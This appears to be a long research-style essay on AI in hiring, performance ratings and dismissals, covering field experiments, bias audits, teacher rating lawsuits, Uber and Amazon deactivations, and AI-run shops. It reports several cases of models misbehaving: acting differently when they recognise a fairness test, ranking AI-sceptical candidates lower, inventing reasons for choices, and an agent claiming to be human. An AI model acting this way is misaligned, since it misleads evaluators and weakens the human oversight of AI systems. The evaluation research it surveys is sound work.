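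Assessments of fairness usually start with the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If the warehouse hires 10% of its male applicants and 7% of its female applicants, the ratio is 0.7. American regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The ratio alone cannot establish whether a tool is fair, because the groups may differ in relevant experience, and a tool can select both at the same rate while judging one of them much less accurately.

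### Experiments with real applicants

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested an AI voice agent that interviewed applicants by phone for PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that fills entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 13,557 of these to a human interviewer, 40,103 to the AI, and the rest to a choice between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the applicant's standardised test scores, then decided whether to make an offer.

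| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The firm's recruiters had not expected this. In a survey, 48% predicted that people interviewed by the AI would be less likely to stay, and only 13% predicted that they would be more likely to.

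In both groups, about 82% of people who started work lasted a month, so the AI's advantage was that more applicants started. That still counts in its favour, because recruiters who had just lowered their standards would probably have hired people who left sooner. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel also report no decline in new hires' productivity. They think the AI gathered more useful information. It covered at least ten of the 14 possible topics in half of its interviews, while recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs.

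The experiment is strong evidence that AI can collect information for recruiters at least as well as they can themselves. It does not test the AI's judgement, because recruiters made every hiring decision. They also knew which interviews the AI had conducted and scored those higher, so part of the gain could reflect how recruiters judge interviews they did not conduct. Jabarian discloses that he took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended.

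Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, compared professional recruiters' judgements with those of a commercial AI tool. They advertised real jobs in the United States for programmers, web designers and content creators, and had the recruiters and the tool each score 1,019 applicants' recorded interview answers. A year later they looked the applicants up on LinkedIn. An applicant whose AI score was one standard deviation higher was 7.2 percentage points more likely to have found a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. Only the AI's scores predicted who held a senior post.

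Recruiters seem to have lost accuracy in two familiar ways. Their scores for later answers closely followed their score for the first, with correlations above 0.80, compared with about 0.5 for the AI. Their scores also became less predictive during the working day. Neither the AI nor the recruiters predicted well who would find a new job. The AI's scores explained 2% of the variation (a correlation of about 0.14), and the recruiters' scores explained 0.6% (about 0.08). Because the outcome was success with any employer, these figures are not comparable with validities for performance in a particular job. They support the claim that one commercial tool beat the recruiters at this task, by a margin that matters more to an employer with thousands of applicants than to an individual applicant.

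The AI's shortlist also included more women and minority applicants than the recruiters' did. Men made up 59% of the applicants, 63% of the recruiters' top quarter and 48% of the AI's. By these figures, the recruiters shortlisted women at 0.85 times the rate for men, while the AI shortlisted men at 0.64 times the rate for women, well below the 0.8 threshold. Applicants from underrepresented minorities, mostly Black and Hispanic, made up 30% of the recruiters' top quarter and 37% of the AI's. The AI may have corrected a human bias or introduced a new one. Avery and colleagues found that its scores predicted success about equally strongly for men and women, but this doesn't show whether a man and a woman with the same score were equally likely to succeed.

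Both scorers assessed only the applicants who had stayed. Applicants asked to record answers alone were 45 percentage points less likely to continue than those with no interview, while a live online interview with a person reduced continuation by 17 points. Among the 10% of applicants with the strongest CVs, 92% continued when there was no interview and 44% when there was a recorded one. Women were about five points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview. An employer could adopt a more accurate scorer and still hire worse people because many of the best applicants had left.

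Other experiments suggest that the recording puts people off more than the AI does. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, 78% of applicants given a choice chose to talk to the AI. In an earlier field experiment by Avery and others, AI assessment narrowed the gender gap in completing applications. But applicants can drop out of live AI interviews too. In *Better Together* (2025), only 1,108 of 4,323 applicants for engineering jobs completed one, although the experiment does not show how many would have turned up for a human interviewer.

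### Learning about people whom recruiters reject

Software that learns from past hiring has no performance data on the kinds of applicants recruiters always rejected. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that inconsistent recruiters help to fill those gaps. If recruiters reject every applicant who has been out of work for two years, the software has no evidence to correct their prejudice. If tired or generous recruiters let through 100 of 5,000 such applicants, the software can learn from how those 100 performed. In Cowgill's model, an algorithm can remove the recruiters' bias only if their decisions were inconsistent enough, and otherwise it repeats the bias or makes it worse.

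The inconsistency people complain about in human managers is part of what lets software improve on them. Inconsistent managers sometimes hire people they would usually reject, and software can learn from how those people perform. In Cowgill's field experiment on résumé screening, an algorithm chose candidates who were more likely to accept offers and more productive once hired than those chosen by human screeners. But if employers replace their recruiters with consistent software, these chance hires stop, and the next generation of software learns from a narrower set of people.

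*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) describes an algorithm that deliberately restores some of the variety by adding a bonus to an applicant's score when it has little data on similar people. Suppose a firm has interviewed 200 graduates of one college, of whom 30% succeeded, and eight graduates of another, of whom two succeeded. An ordinary predictor scores the colleges at 30% and 25%, so the firm chooses people from the first and never learns more about the second. If the bonus is one standard error, the scores become 33% and 40%, and the firm interviews people from the second college. The bonus shrinks as results come in, so if the success rate there stays at 25%, the firm returns to the first college after about 20 more interviews.

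Li and colleagues simulated this method on past applications for professional-services jobs at a Fortune 500 company. It selected a better and more diverse group of candidates for interview than the company's recruiters had. An ordinary predictor also selected better candidates than the recruiters but chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. "Better" here meant more likely to receive and accept an offer, so the measure of success still depended on people's judgement. Because the method explores, it also gives some interviews to people whom the firm would do better not to see.

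### When only the name changes

To test for discrimination, researchers often give a language model the same application under different names and see whether its decision changes. Early results were alarming. For example, *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds* (Science News Explores) describes an experiment in which AI tools favoured names that sounded white or male. More recent tests mostly find smaller gaps, or gaps in the opposite direction.

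Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles for real entry-level jobs and asked whether each candidate should get a phone screen. The two profiles in a pair differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or of White Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose White names 2.12 percentage points more often. A comparable field experiment found a gap of 1.6 points among human recruiters at large American firms. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. Ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

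Gao and colleagues suggest that newer methods of training models to behave well overcorrected the old bias and have since moved towards neutrality. This is plausible, but their evidence for the old bias comes from a single 2023 model. Bias in either direction is a problem for an employer. It is also a legal issue now that Workday must defend its screening software in court against discrimination claims.

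An average gap also understates how often a name changes the decision. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, gave different answers to the two candidates in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. It favoured the candidate with the Black name in about 2,180 of these and the candidate with the White name in about 1,460, and the difference between them is the 3-point gap. If the two numbers had been equal, the gap would have been zero, even though the name would still have decided the outcome in 15% of pairs. The best model on this measure changed its answer in about 2% of pairs.

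The newest audit in this group found even less racial bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. They asked each model to rate applicants, accept or reject them, and rank them in groups of four. None of their 36 planned comparisons between White applicants and other groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty for Black applicants as large as the biggest racial gap reported in an earlier study of charitable aid. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, which was comparable to or larger than any effect of race.

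In their audit, the models always gave equal rankings to four identical applications shown side by side under different names, but 89% of the time they also described the request, unprompted, as a test of fairness or bias. That share fell to 2% when the researchers disguised the comparison among applications of varying quality. A perfect score on an obvious test is therefore weak evidence of how a model treats real applicants. The results from the disguised test are more informative, but they come from only 12 base résumés.

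Models that show little bias in simple hiring tests can become biased when given more context. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that adding a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% made interview rates differ between groups by up to 12%. Telling the models to avoid bias, which had worked in simpler tests, no longer helped. Altering the models' internal representations of race and gender kept the gap below 2.5%. These were 2025 models, so the size of the effect may have changed.

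Many recent models show little or no average gap between groups in simple tests that vary the candidate's name, but the gap depends on the model and the setting. An employer therefore can't infer from published audits that its own tool, with its own instructions, is fair.

### Small differences and irrelevant details

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can recognise the better-qualified of two applicants. The researchers created résumés that met the requirements of real job descriptions, then made a second version of each by adding or removing one, two or three relevant qualifications. A model could pick either résumé or declare a tie. When the two differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly about 90% of the time, GPT-5 about 87%, and Llama 3.3 70B about 47%. When they differed by three,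 Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were right about 99% of the time.

Comparing these résumés is much easier than predicting job performance, because the better résumé contains everything in the weaker one plus something more. Accuracy also fell by nine points on average when the researchers used real people's résumés. But in most of the models, over 90% of the errors were false ties. These do little harm if the employer has a person review both applicants after a tie, but they matter much more if the employer's software forces the model to choose.

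When two applicants were equally qualified but their résumés hinted at race or gender, most models chose one instead of declaring a tie in more than a tenth of cases. Some gave invented reasons for the choice, such as better formatting. When the researchers prohibited ties, the models tended to choose women and Black candidates, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference. Castleman and colleagues stress that accuracy and fairness are separate, so a model can be good at identifying qualifications and still choose by race in close cases.

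A model's response to an applicant's qualifications also depends on how the question is asked. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) compared ways of asking about the same applicant and found that scores out of 100 changed most when three qualifications were added or removed, while yes-or-no answers changed least. An employer who asks for a yes or no therefore lets the model make the shortlisting decision and gets the type of answer least sensitive to changes in qualifications.

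Models also respond to details that should make no difference. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, found that some systems for retrieving and ranking applicants reacted about as much to edits unrelated to race or gender as to edits that signalled them. They suggest that part of what looks like discrimination is general brittleness. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tests how models score the same interview answers in confident and hedged wording. A model may give a lower score to a candidate who says "I think" more often, even though she is not necessarily worse at the job. If one group hedges more than another, this can lead to unequal selection.

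*LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) reports that most of the models tested ranked a résumé lower if the candidate expressed scepticism about AI, even though the sceptical version was professional and emphasised verification, accountability and human oversight. Several also favoured candidates who expressed trust in AI. An employer that screened this way for years would end up with fewer people inclined to check its AI systems, which could affect who later supervises an AI manager.

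### When applicants use AI too

Applicants now use language models to write résumés that other language models evaluate. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 human-written résumés from before such tools were common and had several models produce their own versions. As evaluators, the models strongly preferred their own versions to the human originals, even after the researchers controlled for quality. On the researchers' measure, this bias ranged from 67% to 82% across the major models. The models' preferences were less consistent when they compared their own writing with another model's. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own text over that of two other models, while GPT-4o showed no consistent preference.

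In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used for screening were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. Instructing the model to ignore where a résumé came from, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%. The models in that study are old, but *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) still reports a preference for some models' writing that is independent of the candidate's quality.

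An employer that measured only validity would hardly notice such a bias. Suppose a score has a validity of 0.44, and half of the applicants, regardless of ability, gain a quarter of a standard deviation by using the favoured model. If the employer shortlists a tenth of the pool, it selects 12.2% of those applicants and 7.8% of the others. The first group is about 55% more likely to be shortlisted, yet the validity falls only from 0.440 to 0.437. Comparing men's and women's results would not reveal the problem either, unless one group used the favoured model more than the other.

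Written applications also reveal less about applicants now that AI can write them. A letter tailored to the job used to suggest that the applicant had made some effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) used a language model to score how closely written proposals fitted job posts, and the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other. But even a perfectly accurate score reveals little about the applicant if another model wrote the letter in a few seconds.

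### Rejecting people without a reviewer

None of these experiments let software reject applicants on its own and then measured whom the employer had lost. People made the hiring decisions in Jabarian and Henkel's study, and Li and colleagues worked with past applications. Luna, which chose staff for Andon Market, has made far too few hires to measure its accuracy or fairness. The evidence does not support the claim that AI can safely reject applicants without review, and some of it points to specific dangers.

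Automated hiring can reject applicants for reasons unrelated to their ability. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, 7% of AI interviews ran into technical problems and 5% ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI. A system that automatically rejected everyone with an incomplete interview could turn away up to 12% of applicants for one of these two reasons. A recruiter who reads the transcript can tell a dropped call from a bad answer.

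Human review helps less with ordinary prediction errors. The formula with a validity of 0.44 missed 71 of the 100 best pickers in the warehouse's pool, but experts who relied on their overall impressions would have missed 79. A reviewer adds most when she has information the software lacks, rather than just another opinion of the same file. She may also adopt the software's bias, as Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) warn in *No Thoughts Just AI*. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites two studies in which applicants felt better about the employer if a manager reviewed an AI's rejection, but cautions that favourable reactions do not prove a process valid.

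Accuracy figures for a purpose-built product need the same scrutiny. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared Match Score, a model trained on hiring data, with general-purpose language models. If one successful and one unsuccessful candidate are picked at random, Match Score ranks the successful one higher 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best language model. But Castleman and colleagues point out that the comparison judged the models by how closely their choices matched the people employers had already hired. A tool can therefore score well by reproducing recruiters' mistakes.

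A system could also decide only the clear cases. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) proposes that automated interview scoring should abstain when the evidence is insufficient or the decision is unstable. Its benchmark uses synthetic interviews and reference judgements made with AI assistance, so it can't establish whether abstaining leads to better hires. But the idea fits Castleman and colleagues' finding that when the stronger models made mistakes, it was mostly by declaring a tie.

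An employer can estimate how many suitable applicants its software rejects by interviewing a random sample of them, without telling the interviewers which applicants were rejected. The sample has to be fairly large. If the owner interviews 20 rejected applicants and finds none worth hiring, up to 14% of all those rejected could still be suitable, at the usual 95% confidence level. To bring that figure below 3%, she would have to interview 100 and again find none worth hiring, and 100 is also the number of jobs she has to fill.

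## How reliable automated ratings and dismissals are

An employer can interview some of the applicants its software rejected to learn whether any were good candidates. Dismissals are harder to check, because once a worker has left, nobody can see whether her work would have recovered. The software also has weaker evidence for dismissals than for hiring decisions, and wrongly dismissing someone does more harm than wrongly rejecting an applicant.

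### Why dismissal is harder to automate than hiring

Few workers do anything that merits dismissal, so a system with a low rate of false alarms can still be wrong about many of the people it flags. Suppose a company has 10,000 workers, of whom 200 deserve to be dismissed. Its system catches 90% of those 200 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,800. It flags 180 people correctly and 98 by mistake, so about 35% of those it flags do not deserve dismissal.

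The vendor could truthfully advertise this system as 98.8% accurate, because it is right about 9,882 of the 10,000 workers, but software that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate. For fewer than 5% of flags to be mistaken, the system could wrongly flag at most nine of the 9,800 workers who did not deserve dismissal, or about one in a thousand. If only 50 workers deserved dismissal and the two error rates stayed the same, more than two-thirds of the flags would be mistaken.

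A hiring system usually judges an applicant once, but a system that monitors staff may judge them every month. If it wrongly flags a random 1% of blameless workers each month, about 11% of them will be flagged at least once within a year. Some causes of error persist, however, so the same people are flagged repeatedly. Pickers assigned to an aisle of heavy goods, for example, would be wrongly flagged month after month, and a manager could easily mistake the repetition for confirmation.

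The system can also affect the data it uses to rate workers. A picker's rate depends on her aisle and shift, and an AI manager that sets the rota controls both. If it moves slow pickers to shifts with fewer colleagues to help them, their rates may fall further and seem to confirm the low rating. Lateness, the ground on which Luna acted against a worker at Andon Market, is easier to verify than fraud or poor work because it shows up in a timesheet, while the other two usually require a judgement about causes.

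An employer bears only part of the cost of a wrongful dismissal, so it may act on weaker evidence than it should. Suppose that wrongly dismissing a picker costs the warehouse $5,000 for a replacement and the picker $25,000 in lost income, while keeping someone who deserves dismissal costs the warehouse $10,000 more than replacing them would. If the warehouse counts only its own costs, it gains on average by dismissing anyone who is more than 33% likely to deserve it. If it also counts the losses of blameless workers, it should wait until the probability exceeds 75%. A flag from the system above is right 65% of the time, so the warehouse would act on it in the first case but not in the second.

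### What teachers' test-score ratings showed

The best-studied automated ratings of workers are the "value-added" scores of American schoolteachers. These estimate how much a teacher contributed to her pupils' progress by comparing their gains on standardised tests with those of similar pupils elsewhere. Between 2010 and 2015, many states passed laws requiring teacher evaluations to include objective measures such as test scores, according to Education Week (2017). Teachers' unions filed more than a dozen lawsuits in response.

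Some rating errors are due to chance, since a class may include a few unusually quick pupils one year and a few unhappy ones the next. Schochet and Chiang (2013), in *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance*, estimated how often this would lead to mistakes about teachers in the upper elementary grades. When a district compares a teacher with the average, the likely error rate is about 35% with one year of data and 25% with three. These errors include singling out an average teacher and missing one who is worse than average. The corresponding overall rates for false positives and false negatives are lower, at 10% and 20%. Waiting three years for more data reduces errors, but it also leaves any bad teachers in their classrooms for that time.

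More data does not correct for lasting differences in which pupils a teacher gets. The Economic Policy Institute describes a test in which a researcher ran a value-added model backwards. Pupils' fifth-grade teachers were good predictors of their fourth-grade test scores, which those teachers could not have affected. The value-added scores must therefore have reflected something besides teaching, such as how schools assign pupils to classes. A school that always gives struggling pupils to its most patient teacher puts her at a lasting disadvantage in the ratings.

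Automated ratings can also be wrong because of calculation errors. *D.C. Discloses Mistakes in 'Value Added' Scores* (Ujifusa, 2014) reports that a contractor in Washington, D.C., miscalculated the value-added scores of 44 of the 440 teachers whom the district rated this way in 2012–13. Half of the 44 got a lower rating than they should have, and one lost their job as a result. The district said it was trying to reinstate that teacher.

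### Houston's secret scores

A teacher in Houston would have struggled to discover such a mistake because the software company SAS, which licensed the scoring system to the city's school district, kept its method secret from both teachers and the district. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the district defined effective teaching by the scores, set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and judged principals partly on whether it met that goal. Between 20% and 25% of those teachers left in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014.

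The system divided each teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, and put everyone below −2 in the lowest of five groups. Even if the model is perfect, about 23 in every 1,000 exactly average teachers will land in that group by chance. An expert for the teachers pointed out that there was no meaningful difference between −1.99 and −2.01, yet the two results led to different ratings.

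The district admitted that it never verified or audited the scores and that teachers could not reproduce their own. The teachers' expert, who had far more access to the code than any teacher, could not reproduce them either. If someone found an error, the district would not promptly correct it. Recalculating one score meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change every other teacher's result. The judge concluded that a teacher could not be sure of her own score without access to the data behind everyone else's.

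The Houston school district argued that a score was only one factor in a dismissal. The judge found it hard to believe that a hearing officer would disregard the number that the district used to define an ineffective teacher. The teachers also alleged that supervisors had to align their classroom ratings with the scores. The district denied this, and the court left the dispute open. If the teachers were right, the classroom ratings gave them no independent protection against a bad score.

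The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests after someone had destroyed the samples. An appeals court had held that they were entitled to test the samples themselves. The judge reasoned that Houston's teachers likewise needed a way to check their scores, and he let their claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure go to trial. If secrecy made checking the scores impossible, the remedy was to drop the policy and let SAS keep its trade secrets.

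The ruling favoured the teachers only on whether they could verify their scores. The judge dismissed their other claims, including the claim that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational way of judging them. Governments may constitutionally use "blunt tools which may produce only marginal results", and one of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results. The district settled before trial in October 2017, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores that they cannot independently test or challenge, according to a union statement reproduced by Ravitch (2017) in *Good news VAM is dead in Houston*. The constitutional right to a fair procedure binds only public employers, so a picker in a private warehouse could not have brought this case.

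### Washington's dismissal threats

The strongest evidence in favour of tough ratings also comes from teachers. In 2009, Washington introduced a system called IMPACT that scored teachers from 100 to 400. A teacher who scored below 250 but avoided the lowest category had one year to improve or lose her job. *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (Dee and Wyckoff, 2013) compared teachers just below that line with teachers just above it, who faced no such threat. Before the next year, 31% of those just below the line left the district's schools, compared with about 20% of those just above it. The threatened teachers who stayed improved by 0.27 of a standard deviation more than those just above the line. The 2015 journal version gives the same estimates.

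The What Works Clearinghouse (2014), a federal service that reviews education research, decided that the 2013 version of the study did not meet its standards because it lacked the information needed to rule out differences between the two groups of teachers at the start. Later work makes the finding more credible. Dee, James and Wyckoff (2019), in *Is Effective Teacher Evaluation Sustainable?*, studied a revised version of IMPACT and again found that teachers threatened with dismissal were more likely to leave, with somewhat weaker evidence that those who stayed got better. Outside observers made about 40% of the classroom visits, and the earlier study had found similar gains in their ratings and the principals', which eases the concern that principals gave higher marks to colleagues they wanted to save.

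This is only limited support for automated ratings, because people did most of the rating. About 80% of Washington's general-education teachers taught grades or subjects that had no value-added score. Classroom observation made up three-quarters of these teachers' result. Trained evaluators visited up to five times a year and marked nine aspects of teaching. The district reduced the weight of test scores over time, after teachers objected to them. An employer who wants to copy Washington's results would have to pay for observers as well as software.

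The results also don't show that the system threatened the right individuals. The two groups are comparable because landing just above or just below 250 is close to a matter of luck, which also means that the teachers under threat were, on average, no worse than those who escaped it. A dismissal threat can improve a workforce while being arbitrary for the people nearest the cutoff. A teacher who scored 249 therefore has grounds for complaint, even though the school district may reasonably be satisfied with the overall effect.

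### Uber, Ola and the people said to be involved

On digital platforms, the software often has much less information than an evaluator in a classroom. Uber looked for fraud by applying dozens of rules to its drivers' data. Its procedures required two employees of its risk team to agree before it closed an account permanently, and they were supposed to consider facts beyond the software's findings. Four drivers who had lost their accounts sued in the Netherlands. In 2021 a lower court accepted that the two employees made the final decision, as WageIndicator's *March 2021* records.

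In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had dismissed three of the four drivers by automated means alone, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. The company had not explained how its staff influenced those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or asked for their side. Fountain Court Chambers quotes the court's finding that the staff reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the reviewers worked in Kraków, and that the court had no examples or figures for cases they had decided on the basis of a conversation with a suspended driver.

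The fourth driver lost this part of the case because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. An interview can supply information missing from the data. For example, a detour that looks like an attempt to inflate the fare may have been caused by a closed road, and usually only the driver knows that. The court ruled on how Uber made its decisions, so its judgment does not establish whether any of the four drivers was guilty.

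In a linked case, drivers for Ola, a rival company, won access to more of the data about them. They had asked about a "fraud probability score" and an earnings profile, and the court held that Ola must tell them enough to understand or challenge its decisions (summarised by WageIndicator). *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* (Lomas, 2023) reported that the court counted driver ratings among the automated decisions. Uber claimed trade secrecy, as Houston had done on SAS's behalf, and also lost. In October 2023 the court found that Uber had still not complied and imposed penalties of €584,000, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

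In August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority imposed a much larger fine, nearly €825 million, on Uber for conduct between 2018 and 2022. More than 170 French drivers had complained to the French regulator, CNIL, which worked with the Dutch authority. CNIL's statement, *Automated decisions* (2026), describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in suspensions for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. Uber disputes this and is appealing. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that fraud suspensions were usually brief (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

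Uber also said that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure gives some idea of scale but not of accuracy, because it doesn't separate those who drove badly from those who had a run of unreasonable passengers. The regulator has published no count of the drivers affected, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), although it says Uber has stopped the practice. Neither the court rulings nor the fine provides an error rate.

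### Amazon's warehouses and delivery drivers

Amazon's warehouses are the closest real equivalent of the picker's employer. In a 2018 letter to the American labour board, published by The Verge in 2019, an Amazon lawyer described a system that tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity without input from supervisors. Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers at one Baltimore warehouse for low productivity in roughly a year. The company said that supervisors could override the system.

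An automated rating system can measure a warehouse worker's rate correctly and still misjudge her if the target is unfair for her aisle. Checking the scanner's arithmetic would not reveal this kind of error. The Amazon Flex driver in Diez's account was worse off because he did not know which measurement to check.

Amazon has published no error rate for either system. The number of overrides would not show how often a system is wrong, because a supervisor who rarely overrides it may be satisfied with it, too busy to check it, or worried about her own rating.

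### Language models as performance raters

Language models extend automated rating to office work, where there are no scans to count. A model can read a year of messages, project notes and comments from colleagues, then write an appraisal or suggest a grade. Many employers in the Singapore survey used AI to manage performance, though that includes much more than grading.

The weaknesses that appeared in hiring experiments could affect appraisals too. An employee who writes "I think the fault is in the invoice file" could score below a colleague who is equally right but sounds more certain. Employees who draft their self-assessments with the same model that grades them might gain an advantage. If a manager asked a model to rank a team before redundancies, the order of the names could affect the ranking. The hiring experiments suggest which errors to check for, but none of them measured how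 accurately a model grades real employees, so they don't show how common those errors are.

Inconsistency is the easiest fault to measure and to reduce. Suppose a model's score for the same file varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a score below 60 leads to a formal warning. An employee whose scores average 65 would fall below 60 in about 16% of single runs. If the employer averages four independent runs, the chance drops to about 2%. Extra runs, like extra years of test data for teachers, reduce random error but not bias, so if a model gives lower scores for hedged wording, averaging won't correct that.

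Measuring an error rate also requires knowing the right answer. Researchers can construct that answer for a résumé with one missing qualification. For an appraisal, they usually substitute the manager's grade, which may reflect favouritism. Better evidence would come from results that neither the manager nor the model had judged, such as faults that customers later found in the work, but many jobs produce few such results.

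### Why outsiders cannot calculate the error rate

Nobody can calculate the 35% in the example of the 10,000 workers without knowing whom the system flagged and which of them deserved it. Outsiders normally know neither. They hear from workers who complain, sue or answer surveys, and those workers differ from the rest. Suppose 60 of the 278 flagged workers appeal and 30 succeed. The success rate is 50%, and successful appeals are 11% of all flags, but neither figure is the error rate, because some blameless workers never appeal.

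Official dismissal figures also have gaps. Houston told four teachers that its board had accepted a recommendation to dismiss them over their scores. The union counted 12 members whose contracts the district had ended for that reason. All 12 resigned, retired or moved to another post before completing the formal proceedings, so a count of completed dismissals would include none of them. In Washington, too, much of the effect came from teachers who left voluntarily.

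The employer is in a better position because it could ask an investigator who has not seen the system's conclusion to look into a random sample of flagged workers and talk to each of them. About 90 cases would be enough to estimate the share of mistaken flags to within ten percentage points. To learn how many offenders the system misses, the investigator would also have to look at workers it did not flag. Only 20 of the 9,722 unflagged workers in the example deserve dismissal, so a sample of 90 would probably include none of them.

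## What AI agents do when they run a business with staff and a budget

Few employers let outsiders see how their systems treat staff. Andon Labs puts AI agents in charge of small real businesses, such as Andon Market, and publishes what they do, including the embarrassing parts. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs' founders say they expect such businesses to come anyway and would rather run the first ones themselves, monitoring every interaction. They also have a commercial interest. *Andon Labs*, a profile on the website of Y Combinator, one of the company's investors, gives its aim as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". Successes and amusing failures both bring the company publicity, which is a reason to rely more on the counts it publishes than on the anecdotes it chooses.

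### From a vending machine to a shop and a café

The forerunner was Project Vend, in which Andon Labs and Anthropic had an AI agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's office. In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Claudius claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and Anthropic's staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, rewrote the instructions, and added tools for tracking customers and stock. The shop then rarely had a losing week, but Claudius remained naive about contracts, security threats and impostors. Because the model, instructions and tools all changed, the results don't show how much the better model contributed to the improvement.

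Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna, opened in April 2026 with human employees. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on the shop, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It sees the shop through security cameras, and customers pay by picking up a telephone and talking to it.

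Andon Café in Stockholm opened the same month under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. According to Business Today (2026), Mona hired the baristas, found a coffee supplier, set the menu prices, managed the accounts and applied for food permits. The baristas make and serve the coffee.

Neither agent is as independent as this suggests. Andon Labs legally employs the San Francisco staff. NBC News reports that Andon Labs' team opened Luna's bank and email accounts, gave it a list of priorities before the launch, and still approves significant purchases. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market blog post in Luna's name, describes the agent making dozens of decisions a day on suppliers, prices, orders and rotas, mostly without human input, and turning to "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. This is the agent's own account, so it is weaker evidence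 than a log. Petersson said that Andon Labs would also step in if a decision was illegal or unethical. Luna therefore makes everyday decisions alone but can only propose large purchases and, as it turned out, dismissals.

### How the agents spent the money

By late April, Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold about $2,000 worth, the founders told Good Morning America. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports an early loss of around $13,000. This equals the difference between those two figures, so it may leave out the rent and count unsold stock as worthless. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026), which relays a report in TIME, gives a loss of nearly $40,000 after five months, or about $8,000 a month, slightly more than the rent of $7,500. Luna calculated that the shop had to take in around $500 a day to cover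 its monthly costs.

Some of its purchases were plainly mistaken. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spare ones on sale. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to paint the shopfront, apparently because it had trouble with a menu of locations. It also kept reordering products that did not sell, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*

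Mona, an AI agent running a café in Stockholm, made similar mistakes. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account that Mona ordered 120 eggs even though the café had no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. By mid-May, the café had sold about $5,700 worth of food and drink, and less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000, though some of the money spent had gone on opening the business.

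These purchases were cheap mistakes that any employee could spot. Axel Backlund, the other co-founder, thinks Luna's larger weakness is strategic. Luna can buy stock, set reasonable prices and find staff, he said, but may need something more to combine those tasks into a profitable shop. His view fits Holmström's warning that success at one step is weak evidence about the next. It also fits the contrast with simulations, where AI agents running a vending machine can turn a profit, according to Accounting Today.

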